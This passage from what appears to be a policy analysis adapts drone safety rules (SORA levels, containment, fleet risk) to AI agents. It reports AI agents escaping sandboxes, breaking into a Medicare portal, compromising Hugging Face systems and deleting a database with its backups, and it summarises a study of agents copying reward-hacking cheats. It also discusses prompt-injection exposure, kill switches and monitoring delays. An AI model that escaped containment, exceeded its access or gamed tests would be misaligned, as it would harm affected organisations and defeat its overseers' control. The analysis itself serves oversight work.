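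A company that writes a safety case to win approval may look only for evidence in its favor. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft is an example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had failed to identify the danger. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

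An authority could guard against this by asking for the strongest evidence against each claim and paying someone to attack the argument. For Agent B, an outside tester might spend a week trying to reach the backup store with the agent's credentials. The company should also state in advance what would make it withdraw the claim, such as one failed restoration or the discovery of a second key.

Agent C would need a different argument, because its job depends on judging what strangers tell it. For the financial claim, its company could cite the payment cap, which would limit losses to €3,000 a day even if every refund were wrong. But the cap doesn't protect customers whose valid refund requests the agent refuses. To show that Agent C treats them properly, the company would need people to recheck a random sample of its refusals.

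## Combining the grades into one level of demand

In step 7 of SORA, the operator combines the flight's ground and air risk classes into its SAIL. Both classes already include credit for precautions. EASA assigns the levels as follows:

| Air risk class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
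| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The ground class and the air class each correspond to a level, and the flight gets the higher of the two. Ground classes 1 and 2 correspond to level I, and each class above that adds one level, up to VI for class 7. Air classes a, b, c and d correspond to levels I, II, IV and VI. This rule reproduces all 24 entries.

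The surveyor's suburban flight is in ground class 4, which calls for SAIL III, and air class b, which calls for SAIL II, so it gets the higher of the two, SAIL III. If the surveyor flew in air class d, near a busy airport, the flight would be SAIL VI even over ground closed to everyone else, because closing the ground doesn't protect people in a passing airliner.

Taking the higher level makes sense because SORA has separate targets for deaths on the ground and collisions in the air. Suppose the ground target allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours and the air target allows one per 10,000. A drone that loses control once per 10,000 hours meets both.

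### How often an operation may lose control

Each SAIL level corresponds to a maximum rate of losing control of about 10^−SAIL per flight hour. The Dutch regulator, ILT, states this rule in the containment paper in Transpordiamet's document register.

| SAIL | Losses of control allowed | Losses of control per death on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 flight hours | 100,000 |
| II | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
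| III | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| V | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| VI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The last column applies when the ground class sets the level. A commenter in EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on design rules for the two highest levels gives the figures for SAIL III and V, and the other figures follow from the target of one death per million hours. At SAIL VI, a loss of control kills one person on average, so the operator must almost never lose control to meet the target.

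EASA nonetheless says that the SAIL "is not quantitative". Officially, a level is a set of objectives plus evidence that the operator has met them, and an operation that meets them should achieve the level's rate. JARUS says that people have historically used these objectives to keep drone flights safe, and that the objectives reflect the collected experience of many experts. The link between the objectives and the rates is therefore mostly expert judgement. Some of the numbers may also change, because the CAA is working with JARUS on updated accident data.

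The levels for the air classes are harder to check because JARUS lists its annex on the theory of air risk as still in preparation. The paper in Transpordiamet's register contains worst-case traffic figures that JARUS used to study drones that fly away. In class c, a drone comes within about 600 metres of a crewed aircraft once per flight hour. One in ten of these encounters becomes a near miss, and one in 100 near misses becomes a collision, at least for drones up to 3 metres across. The result is one collision per 1,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the target.

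If a drone lost control in one hour in 10,000 and avoided every aircraft the rest of the time, it would just meet the target. That rate of losing control is the one for SAIL IV. The same calculation gives exactly SAIL II for class b, but for class d it gives one hour in ten million, which is ten times stricter than SAIL VI. JARUS may have chosen the levels in some other way, but they are at least roughly consistent with its traffic figures.

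### What the operator has to show

SORA's 17 operational safety objectives cover the operator, the crew, the drone and the services it relies on. The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet each one. In EASA's version, a SAIL I operator has to show compliance with only eight objectives, all at low robustness. SAIL III requires high robustness for one objective, SAIL IV for four, SAIL V for 15 and SAIL VI for all 17.

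The jump from SAIL IV to V is by far the largest. When EASA consulted on its design rules for SAIL V and VI, commenters called the step steep and disproportionate. EASA replied that the higher levels involve greater risk and complexity, and made no fundamental change.

Five of the objectives show how the demands grow. A dash means that the operator doesn't have to show compliance.

| Objective | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Counterpart for an agent |
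|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent operator | – | Low | Medium | High | High | High | Trained staff, incident records, outside audit |
| Safe and reliable design | – | – | Low | Medium | High | High | Exists for the surrounding software, not for the model |
| Adequate external services | Low | Low | Medium | High | High | High | Contract with the model's supplier |
| Recovery from human error | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Confirmation screens, undo |
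| Fitness for adverse conditions | – | – | Medium | High | High | High | Tests on garbled and hostile inputs |

The requirements for operator competence transfer easily to AI agents. At SAIL II, a drone operator needs written checklists and procedures for maintenance and training. At SAIL III, it must also keep checking that it follows its authorisation, analyse incidents and report design faults to the designer. The authority audits it before the first flight, though a desk review may be enough. From SAIL IV upwards, the operator needs a formal certificate. Agent B's company could meet similar requirements, and requiring it to report faults to the model's supplier would be useful in itself.

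Design reliability is the hardest to transfer. At SAIL III, the designer analyses what could fail and declares that the design minimises the hazards. At SAIL IV, the designer also needs a plan for detecting and managing failures, and EASA verifies the design. At SAIL V and VI, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and the drone needs a type certificate, the kind of design approval that ordinary aircraft have.

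An engineer can trace what happens when a motor stops, but can't list all the ways a language model might misread a bug report. EASA has the same difficulty with AI inside drones. It says its guidance for these two levels is not sufficient to show that AI components meet their safety objectives, and it advises designers who want to use AI to contact it early. France's aviation authority wanted to make that contact compulsory, but EASA kept it as a recommendation.

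For external services such as satellite navigation, a declaration is enough at the two lowest levels. At SAIL III, the operator needs evidence, such as a service contract, and must monitor the services that critical systems depend on. From SAIL IV up, the operator must demonstrate the services' performance, and the authority checks the claim. For many agents, the most important external service is the model. A contract for Agent C's model could require notice before any update, and the company could run a few standard refund requests each morning to check whether the answers have changed.

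Recovery from human error covers features that catch or undo a person's mistake, such as safety pins and low-fuel alerts. An engineer who tells Agent B to delete "old orders" may forget that some are still unpaid. The system could show how many unpaid orders the command would delete, and it could keep the deleted rows for a week.

A related objective requires a drone to have automatic protection against pilot commands that would exceed its performance limits, but EASA waives this if no pilot is in the loop. An authority that copied the rule literally would exempt an agent whose steps nobody approves, even though that lack of approval is the main reason the agent needs limits. The objective would have to be changed to cover the agent's own commands, as the row limits on Agent B's database do.

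### The table applied to the three agents

An authority could apply the table unchanged by using the harm class in place of the ground class and the exposure class in place of the air class. Both scales are illustrations, so the exact levels matter less than their order.

| Agent | Harm class | Exposure class | Level from harm | Level from exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, coding in a disposable copy | 1 | a | I | I | I |
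| B, maintaining a live database | 6 | c | V | IV | V |
| B with a tested backup | 5 | c | IV | IV | IV |
| C, paying small refunds | 3 | d | II | VI | VI |

The results for Agents A and B look sensible. Agent A's company would have little to prove. Agent B's company could move down a level by building a backup that restores the orders before customers notice, and would then have to meet four objectives at high robustness rather than 15. JARUS advises drone operators to agree on the grades and the SAIL with the authority before they collect their evidence. Agent B's company should do the same, so that it learns how much the backup would reduce its requirements before paying for hundreds of thousands of trials.

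The result for Agent C is absurdly strict. If one task counts as one flight hour, level VI would allow Agent C, which handles 10,000 requests a month, one undeserved refund about every eight years. Level V would allow Agent B, which handles 40 reports a day, to destroy the company's order records about every seven years.

Agent C's company also couldn't lower the agent's level by reducing the harm. Even if it cut the largest refund to €1, the agent would still be at level VI, because exposure class d requires level VI at every harm class in the table.

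Harmless agents that read the web have a similar problem. Suppose a student runs an agent that summarises web pages inside a sealed, disposable copy of a computer. The worst it can do is write a bad summary, so its harm class is 1. But its exposure class is c, which puts it at level IV, the same level as Agent B with its backup.

### Two accidents or one

The rule works for drones because a crash on the ground and a collision in the air are different accidents with different victims. A drone that hits a helicopter over an empty field can kill the people on board, however few people live below.

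The air targets also account for the size of the accident. In the analysis in Transpordiamet's register, ILT assumes that a collision kills 500 people in an airliner or five in a light aircraft. The targets are one collision per billion flight hours for airliners and one per ten million for light aircraft, so both equate to one death per two million flight hours, half the rate of the ground target. The air class can therefore set a level on its own.

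Exposure doesn't work like this. If a hostile bug report tricks Agent B into deleting the order records, the company loses the same records that it would lose if the agent deleted them by mistake. The attack is another cause of the same accident. In simplified form:

expected harm per task = (chance of failure by mistake + chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds) × size of the harm

Exposure affects what is inside the brackets, while the harm class grades what is outside them. Using the table unchanged means grading contact with hostile strangers as a separate disaster, comparable to hitting an airliner, even when the strangers can gain only a €30 refund.

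Exposure can somewhat affect the size of the harm. A random fault might delete a few hundred rows, whereas an attacker would look for the most valuable ones. But the harm class is already based on the worst credible outcome, so it should include what an attacker would aim for. If a hijacked Agent C could send fraudulent emails to thousands of customers, the company should raise its harm class, because the agent's reach is wider than it would be from refunds alone.

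For Agent C, level VI would mostly add requirements that don't address the danger, such as a formal operator certificate and a fully verified design process. A daily cap on refunds would limit the loss more reliably and cost much less. A more cautious regulator might still keep the unchanged table, arguing that attacks are unpredictable and exposed agents therefore need a wide safety margin. This argument has some merit for an agent that could do serious damage.

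### Letting harm set the level

A better rule would set the tolerated failure rate from the harm class alone, using the ground side of the drone table. For example, class 3 would allow one failure in 100 tasks, and class 6 one in 100,000. The exposure class would determine which attacks the company had to include when testing the agent against that rate.

| Exposure class | What the tests must include |
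|---|---|
| a | Ordinary and unusual tasks, with no attacks |
| b | Also false or altered documents from known parties, such as an invoice from a supplier's hacked account |
| c | Also instructions planted in anything that strangers can write |
| d | Also skilled attackers who know the agent's job and can revise their attempts |

An exposed agent would still be harder to approve than a sheltered one with the same harm class. If two agents may each fail once in 1,000 tasks but only one deals with strangers, that one needs better defences to reach the same rate. Adding the two grades together would count exposure twice, because exposure would lower the permitted failure rate and also make that rate harder to achieve.

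Drone regulators already treat bad weather this way. Wind and rain make a drone more likely to lose control but don't make a crash much deadlier, so SORA has no weather class in its table. The operator states the conditions the drone will fly in, and the designer shows that it can handle them. EASA says a drone that will fly in rain at SAIL III doesn't need to pass a full waterproofing standard, as long as the tests represent the rain it will meet.

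Hacking is a closer comparison. The UK CAA's cyber safety guidance bases the strength of the cyber requirements on the robustness that the SAIL already sets for each objective. EASA recommends checking for cyber vulnerabilities, particularly above SAIL III. In both cases, the stakes of the flight determine how much protection the drone needs, and the threat of hackers doesn't raise the SAIL.

With this repair, the three agents come out as follows:

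| Agent | Level before | Level after | Failures tolerated | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | I | 1 in 10 tasks | None |
| C | VI | II | 1 in 100 | Persistent, skilled attackers |
| B with a tested backup | IV | IV | 1 in 10,000 | Planted instructions |
| B | V | V | 1 in 100,000 | Planted instructions |

The order now matches the harm each agent could do. Agent C's company again has a reason to limit the damage, because lowering the harm class to 2 would bring the agent down to level I. The student's web-reading agent drops from level IV to level I. It would still face tests with planted instructions, but it would be allowed to fail one in ten of its tasks.

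### What the repair leaves unsolved

The biggest remaining problem is that an agent's failure rate depends on how often people attack it. In the earlier example, Agent C failed about once in 33,000 requests, which was good enough for level IV. After someone posted the wording of a successful attack, the rate rose to one in 20, too high even for level II, although the agent hadn't changed.

An authority could deal with this by fixing the share of requests that companies must assume are hostile. If it told class d applicants to assume one in ten, Agent C could let at most one attack in ten succeed. If it told class c applicants to assume one in 1,000, Agent B could let at most one attack in 100 succeed at level V. These limits leave no room for the agent's own mistakes, so the actual limits would have to be a little stricter.

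A company can test against limits like these, but the assumed shares would be guesses that greatly affect the result. If the authority assumed that half of all requests to Agent C were hostile, the company could let only one attack in 50 succeed.

The authority would also have to decide how many attempts make up one attack. Even the most resistant agent in the *BrowseSafe++* tests might pass a test that allowed one attempt and fail a test that allowed 64. Agent C's company could refer a customer to a clerk after three refused requests, and the authority could then limit the testers to three attempts per account. This would help only if customers couldn't easily open new accounts.

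Lower levels also accept weaker evidence. At level II, Agent C's company could simply declare that it had tested the agent against skilled attackers, when a careless company might only have asked two employees to try for an afternoon. The authority could make an exception for exposure class d and require an outside tester at every level. That would require stronger evidence for the objective on adverse conditions without tightening the requirements for the other 16 objectives.

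The tolerated rates are also somewhat arbitrary. The tenfold steps between them match the steps between ground classes but not those between harm classes, and the rates can't be derived from a target because nobody has set one for lost databases or wrong refunds. At level II, Agent C could pay 100 undeserved refunds a month. At €30 each, these would cost €3,000, which one shop might regard as a normal expense and another might be unable to afford. An authority could let the company choose the rate if the company bears the whole loss, and set the rate itself if customers would suffer.

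The repair doesn't make level V achievable. Without its backup, Agent B would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take about 20 years of real work at 40 reports a day. Simulated trials would be much faster but would provide weaker evidence. An authority should probably tell Agent B's company to build the backup or let the agent only suggest repairs.

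## What happens when an agent leaves its limits

Even an operator that meets every objective for its SAIL will sometimes lose control of a drone. Most of these drones come down inside the ground risk buffer, but a few fly past it. Step 8 of SORA deals with these flyaways.

### The adjacent area

JARUS uses the term "adjacent area" for the ground beyond the buffer, where a flyaway drone might crash. The area extends from the operational volume as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The surveyor's drone covers 4.5 km in three minutes, so its adjacent area extends the minimum 5 km. For a drone with a top speed of 75 metres per second, the area extends 13.5 km.

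The operator works out the average population density of this area and looks for outdoor crowds within 1 km of the operational volume. These figures, the drone's size and the SAIL determine how robust the containment must be. Containment means the measures that keep a drone inside its permitted limits, or stop it soon after it leaves them. Leaving crowds aside, the requirements for a drone up to 8 metres across are:

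| Average people per km² | SAIL I or II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50,000 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Medium | Low |
| Under 50,000 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Medium | Low | Low |
| Under 5,000 | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 500 | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 50 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If the flight falls outside SORA, the operator can move the flight elsewhere or meet the requirements of a higher SAIL. Smaller drones have lighter containment requirements. A 1-metre drone at SAIL II normally needs only low containment, but it needs medium containment if 100,000 people are at a festival within 1 km.

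Low containment requires that no probable failure can take the drone out of its operational volume. High containment requires that no single failure can take it past the buffer, so the drone needs an independent backup that can end the flight.

### Why a low SAIL can need stronger containment

A flight with a low SAIL may lose control more often, which gives it more chances to fly away. According to the Dutch regulator's paper in Transpordiamet's register, a drone at SAIL II with low containment leaves its operational volume once in 1,000 hours, and the system for ending the flight fails one time in ten. That makes one flyaway per 10,000 hours. High containment reduces the rate to one per million hours.

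SAIL II allows one loss of control per 100 hours, so about one loss in 100 becomes a flyaway with low containment, and one in 10,000 with high. These ratios account for the pattern in the table. An 8-metre drone that crashes among 5,000 people per square kilometre kills 3.25 people on average. At SAIL II with high containment, that means 3.25 deaths per million flight hours. A SAIL IV drone loses control 100 times less often, so it reaches the same figure with low containment. (The figure is about three times SORA's target, the same gap as in the ground risk table.)

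Some operators think these rates are far too pessimistic. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a paper from Dutch drone operators, sets out the assumptions to challenge them. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), the group argues that professional operators have a negligible chance of a flyaway and the adjacent area shouldn't determine their containment. Its members would save money if regulators agreed. But the group also wants EASA and national authorities to require standard reporting of flight safety statistics, which would help settle the question. JARUS accepts that its method may overestimate the risk in some cases and offers a longer calculation as an alternative.

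### A random path that ends by itself

SORA grades the land under the planned flight by its most densely populated patch, but it grades the adjacent area by its average density. JARUS justifies the difference by assuming that a flyaway's direction and duration are random.

Suppose an 8-metre drone has an adjacent area of 570 km², made up of a 10 km² town with 20,000 people per square kilometre and farmland with 10. The average density is about 360, so a SAIL II flight needs medium containment. If the operator had to use the town's density, the flight would fall outside SORA. Using the average is fair as long as the drone is no more likely to head for the town than for a field.

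JARUS also assumed a straight, aimless path when it studied airports. In one of its worst cases, a drone escapes from a runway at Atlanta's airport. It has a 24% chance of heading towards the other runways, and if it does, it crosses four flight paths in about 16 seconds total. The risk is roughly half the target, and JARUS concluded that low containment is enough next to any airspace. If the drone circled over the runways for half an hour, it would spend more than 100 times as long in the way of aircraft.

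A flyaway also ends without anyone's help, because the drone runs out of energy and comes down.

### Agents that are still doing their job

If an agent is still pursuing its task when it leaves its limits, its path is not random. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that was trying to submit its work to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was in a sandbox, a computing environment that blocked outside access. It spent an hour finding a way out and then submitted the work. Earlier models had given up on that step.

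Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The best-documented case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency and retrieved both public and non-public data.

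The known harm was small. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

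In another case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

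An average would have been a poor guide to the Medicare breach because the agent was looking for health spending data, which made it much more likely to try a health agency than a randomly chosen website. So an authority should grade the worst system that an escaped agent might have a reason to enter, as SORA grades the most densely populated area under a planned flight.

An agent's path is at least easier to predict when it has a purpose. If the database refuses a repair, Agent B might look for a key with wider permissions, as the PocketOS agent apparently did. Agent B's company can find and remove such keys beforehand. The agent's purpose may also limit the harm, since an agent looking for spending statistics has little use for a patient's records. But if an attacker has hijacked the agent, the attacker chooses where it goes, and the authority should assume it will enter whichever system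 within reach would allow the most harm.

### No maximum range and no battery

A software agent's reach depends on network connections, credentials and weaknesses in other people's software, so an authority can't draw a 5 km ring around it. The agent may be able to reach a server on another continent in a fraction of a second but not a locked-down machine in the same room. Its company can list only the connections and credentials with any confidence.

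Ending the agent's session may not end the problem either. Suppose Agent B sets up a nightly job that deletes "duplicate" orders. Agent B's key expires at 17:00, but the database may keep running the job under a different account until someone notices. An agent could also create a new credential that outlasts its own, or start a copy of itself on a rented server. The copy would keep running as long as someone paid for the server and the model.

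The company can remove many of these possibilities in advance. Agent B's work doesn't require the power to schedule jobs, create credentials or rent computers. If another agent needs one of these powers, its company could require an expiry date on everything the agent creates, and keep a list of those items so that an engineer can cancel them all at once. An authority could test this by stopping the agent and checking the next day whether anything it started was still running.

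### Containment that doesn't need the agent's cooperation

The obvious response to these cases is to build barriers that work regardless of the agent's goals. OpenAI moved in this direction after finding in September 2026 that a research model had gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It had already announced a two-week pause in some training in August, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs of a new model's hacking abilities.

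In November, OpenAI set out its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the testing agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these gaps in a test is much better than finding them during training, but human engineers had missed them, and a stronger model may find more. The sandbox in the GitHub case had held earlier models, but that was weak evidence that it would hold the next one. This is less of a concern for drone operators, because a drone doesn't get better at escaping its limits.

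OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. But it treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as aviation's will be hard.

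Cutting off an agent's internet access suits training better than most jobs. It would also suit Agent A, but not Agent C. Agent B needs the live database and the bug tracker, so its company could block every other connection. The block wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it also wouldn't prevent a leak through the bug tracker.

SORA's rule about low levels transfers well to Agent A. At level I, the repaired scheme would let the agent fail in one task out of ten, so it could fail 100 times a week if it does 1,000 tasks. If one failure in 100 takes it out of its copy, it would escape about once a week. If the company built a seal that only one failure in 10,000 got through, the agent would escape about once every two years. So a company that has to prove little about how its agent behaves should have to provide strong evidence that the seal works.

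But those rates hold only if each failure gives the agent one chance to escape. If an agent keeps looking for a way out and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it has about a 10% chance of escaping in 1,000 attempts. The company should therefore stop the agent after a few blocked attempts, not just block each one.

### Thirty-five seconds

When barriers fail, someone has to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a job next requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to stored permissions that take time to update. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

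The harm an agent can do in 35 seconds depends on its other limits. If a hijacked Agent C paid one €30 refund a second, it would pay out €1,050, which its company could probably afford. But the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to do its damage. Halting a model also doesn't recall an email or cancel a command that a database has already accepted.

Those 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program triggers a response. In August, OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The AI education firm SmarterX reports that this monitoring will use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

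| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| PocketOS agent deletes the database and backups | 9 seconds |
| OpenAI's stop takes effect after a decision | Up to 35 seconds |
| OpenAI's goal for raising an alert | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's model finds a way out of its sandbox | 1 hour |
| OpenAI documents the Medicare breach | Up to 54 days |

An alert within 30 minutes would have left time to stop the model in the sandbox, provided the monitor flagged the search for a way out as a problem. It would not have helped PocketOS. An authority should therefore ask for the total time from the first bad action to the last, and compare it with the time the agent would need to do its worst damage. If the damage could happen sooner, the company needs a limit that applies before each step, such as the row limits on Agent B's database.

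Perhaps the most useful feature of OpenAI's system is that if someone shuts it down or tampers with it, the company's machines reject all further requests for model output until the system works again. This roughly substitutes for a drone's battery, because the agent stops unless it keeps getting permission to continue. Agent B's company could do the same by issuing a key that lasts ten minutes and renewing it only while the monitoring program is running.

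A battery of this kind works only on systems that check for permission. It wouldn't stop a nightly deletion job that needs no model, or a copy of the agent running on someone else's computer with a model that anyone can download.

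## Many agents operating at once

SORA sets its safety target per flight hour, so the number of deaths it allows grows with the total hours flown. If a city had 1,000 drones in the air day and night, they would fly 8.76 million hours a year. At one death on the ground per million hours, almost nine bystanders would die each year, even if every operator met the target.

### Adding up the flights

Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, adapted two measures that regulators already use for airports and hazardous plants. Collective risk is the expected number of deaths among outsiders in an area in a year. It is the sum of the expected deaths *R* from each of the year's *N* flights:

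collective risk = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

Individual risk is the chance that an unprotected person who always stays in one place is killed within a year. To survive, the person has to escape every flight. If *r* is the chance that a given flight kills them, then:

individual risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_N)

Jiang and colleagues examined European, American and JARUS methods, and found none that added up the risk from many flights over the same area. One American order came closer, because it counted accidents per year rather than per hour. It defined "extremely improbable" as less than once in ten years, so an operator that flew ten times as often had to make each flight ten times safer. But the order applied to each hazard and each operation separately.

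*Safety risk posed to persons on the ground by commercial UAS-based services* (Blom and Jiang, 2021) applies the two measures to an imaginary parcel service. Its drones fly straight from a depot to customers up to 3.1 km away and straight back. They barely meet a limit of 0.076 deaths per million flight hours, which is about 13 times stricter than SORA's. In the Netherlands, individual risk in populated areas near airports and hazardous plants should stay below one in a million per year. The drones exceed this Dutch limit near the depot once residents receive more than 0.8 deliveries each per year, and an estimate for the Paris area is 13.1 deliveries each per year.

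At ten deliveries each, about a fifth of the residents would live where the risk is too high. If the drones met only SORA's looser target, the service would reach the Dutch limit at one delivery per resident about every 16 years. These figures are for someone who is always outdoors, so most residents would face much less risk.

A target per hour is reasonable in that more flights usually deliver more parcels or medicines, and some of the drones may replace vans that would have killed more people. However, a resident under a busy route may get none of these benefits, and their danger depends on the total risk from all the flights. JARUS partly accepts this argument. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* reports that JARUS considers an average per flight hour better suited to passengers, who are at risk throughout a flight, than to people on the ground. JARUS was discussing operators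 who average the population density along a route, but the same reasoning applies to people under many routes.

SORA 2.5 doesn't fix the problem. EASA's 2025 version keeps the target per flight hour, and the CAA uses the same targets in Britain. One assessment can cover many simultaneous flights without raising the SAIL, though EASA does expect operators with many drones in the air to keep them apart.

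America's proposed Part 108, a rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, takes the number of drones into account. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), an operator with a permit could fly only a limited fleet and would need a certificate for a larger one. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* says that the FAA, the American regulator, would review proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Limiting each operator's fleet wouldn't limit the total number of drones over a city, because more operators could start flying there.

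### A hundred failures a day

The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose an agent has one serious failure per 10,000 hours of work, which is more than a year of running without a break. If such agents work a combined million hours a day, they will have about 100 serious failures a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a failure rate of one per million hours.

Individual risk also has an equivalent for AI agents. Suppose 200 companies hold a customer's home address, and each has an agent like Agent B maintaining its database. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the address in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, even though every company could call its own risk small.

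That calculation assumes that the leaks are independent. If the 200 agents were copies that always failed together, the chance of any leak would be only 0.1%, but a failure would cause leaks at all 200 companies. The expected number of leaks is 0.2 a year in both cases, so collective risk can't be used to tell them apart.

### Failures that arrive together

In one fleet of 10,000 agents, each might fail independently, while in another, either every agent works or every agent fails. This difference matters more for a large fleet than for a small one.

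| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent fails on a given day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Failures on a typical day | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Worst day in about 30 years | About 7 failures | 10,000 failures |
| Chance of a first year without failures | Practically zero | 96% |

If each failure wrecks a database and engineers can repair five databases a day, they can keep up with the first fleet's failures. After the second fleet's bad day, they would need about five and a half years to clear the backlog.

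The second fleet's record is also misleading. Three days without a failure amount to 30,000 agent-days, which would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 per agent-day if the agents failed independently. But if they can only fail together, the company has effectively run three trials. An authority that pools the records of many copies should ask which failures the copies could share.

Jiang and colleagues describe a measure that does separate the two fleets, the FN curve, which shows the yearly chance of an accident that kills *n* or more outsiders. Some countries require this chance to stay below C/nᵅ, where *C* sets how strict the limit is and *α* sets how much stricter it gets for large accidents. Britain uses an *α* of 1, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, while the Netherlands uses 2, so they must be a hundred times rarer.

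An authority could draw the same curve for the number of companies that lose their databases at once, but it would first have to decide how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones. Jiang and colleagues think disagreement over *α* makes the curve less useful than collective risk as a common measure. For copies of one model, though, the main danger is the number of companies that could lose their databases on the worst day, which collective risk ignores.

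Drones can also fail together. When several fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, JARUS (2024) recommends examining "common mode failures" and adapting SORA in consultation with the authority. For example, a whole display might depend on one radio link. The same check would make sense for thousands of separate deliveries by drones with the same software.

Agents that share a model can all get the same bad update. Suppose an update makes Agent B treat "archive this order" as an instruction to delete it, and the supplier sends the update to 10,000 companies overnight. If each company receives 40 bug reports a day and one in 100 uses that phrase, about 94% of the companies will lose at least one order within a week. Copies can also fail on the same input without any update. For example, someone might post wording that gets a refund from every copy of Agent C.

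### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agent was instructed not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. It could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat.

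When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label on a cheat strongly affected whether agents copied it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they had no example to copy. Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from cheating after seeing it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

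In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and no work carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, because Vaid didn't control which neighbours cheated, apart from the planted agent.

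Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when it was already labelled as accepted in the file.

These results are good evidence that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. They don't show how often working agents cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one model for the first 14, and gave agents only programming problems with a test they couldn't pass honestly. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

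How an agent responds to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may change with the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

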